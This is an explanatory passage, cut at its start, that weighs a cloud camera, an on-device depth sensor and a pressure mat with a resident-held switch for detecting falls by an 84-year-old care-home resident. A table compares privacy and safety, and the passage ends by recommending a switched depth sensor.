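The first is a camera that sends video to a company's servers. Software there detects falls and scores her mood, and staff can watch the live video. The second is a depth sensor that processes shapes on the device, stores nothing and sends only a fall alert. Nobody can view its images. The third is a pressure mat under her mattress that alerts staff if she leaves her bed at night and doesn't return within fifteen minutes. She holds a switch that turns it off.

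| Design | Informational privacy | Physical privacy | Psychological privacy | Help with falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud camera | Poor: video, logs and scores leave the building | Poor: staff can watch her undress | Poor: it scores her mood, and she may perform for it | Good within the camera's view; staff can check for false alarms |
| On-device depth sensor | Good: only alerts leave the room | Fair: nobody sees her, but a sensor still observes her body | Fair: no mood score, but it may still feel like a camera | Good within its view; staff must go in to check |
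| Pressure mat with her own switch | Good if nobody stores the readings; otherwise they show when she sleeps | Good: no picture, though an alert brings someone in | Good, unless she stays in bed to avoid setting it off | Limited: night only, slower, and nothing when it is off |

These ratings are based on how the devices work, not on a trial. The mat has the advantage of working without seeing her. If she falls in the bathroom at night, a sensor in the bedroom will miss it, but the mat will alert somebody to look for her after fifteen minutes. The mat will miss every fall during the day.

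Evidence about alarms that go off when patients leave their beds is discouraging. In a randomised trial in an American hospital, published in 2012, Ronald Shorr and colleagues found that using many more of these alarms on some wards had no significant effect on the number of falls. But Mrs Pugh's mat is meant to shorten the time she spends on the floor after a fall, not to prevent the fall.

The cloud camera is the hardest to justify. Its only safety advantage over the depth sensor is that staff can check the picture before going in, but the same picture lets them watch her undress. The mood score adds nothing to fall detection. If the home removed both features and kept the alarm, the system would be very similar to the depth sensor.

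Choosing between the other two is harder. Mrs Pugh has fallen twice. If both falls were in the daytime, the mat would have missed them, and lying on the floor for hours can be dangerous at 84. If they were at night on the way to the toilet, the mat might be enough.

She could have both the better alarm and a switch. The home could fit the depth sensor with the same switch as the pressure mat, aim the sensor at the floor instead of the wardrobe, and agree not to record when she turns it off. If she turns it off every evening to undress and forgets to turn it back on, the sensor could remind her once, and she could silence the reminder.
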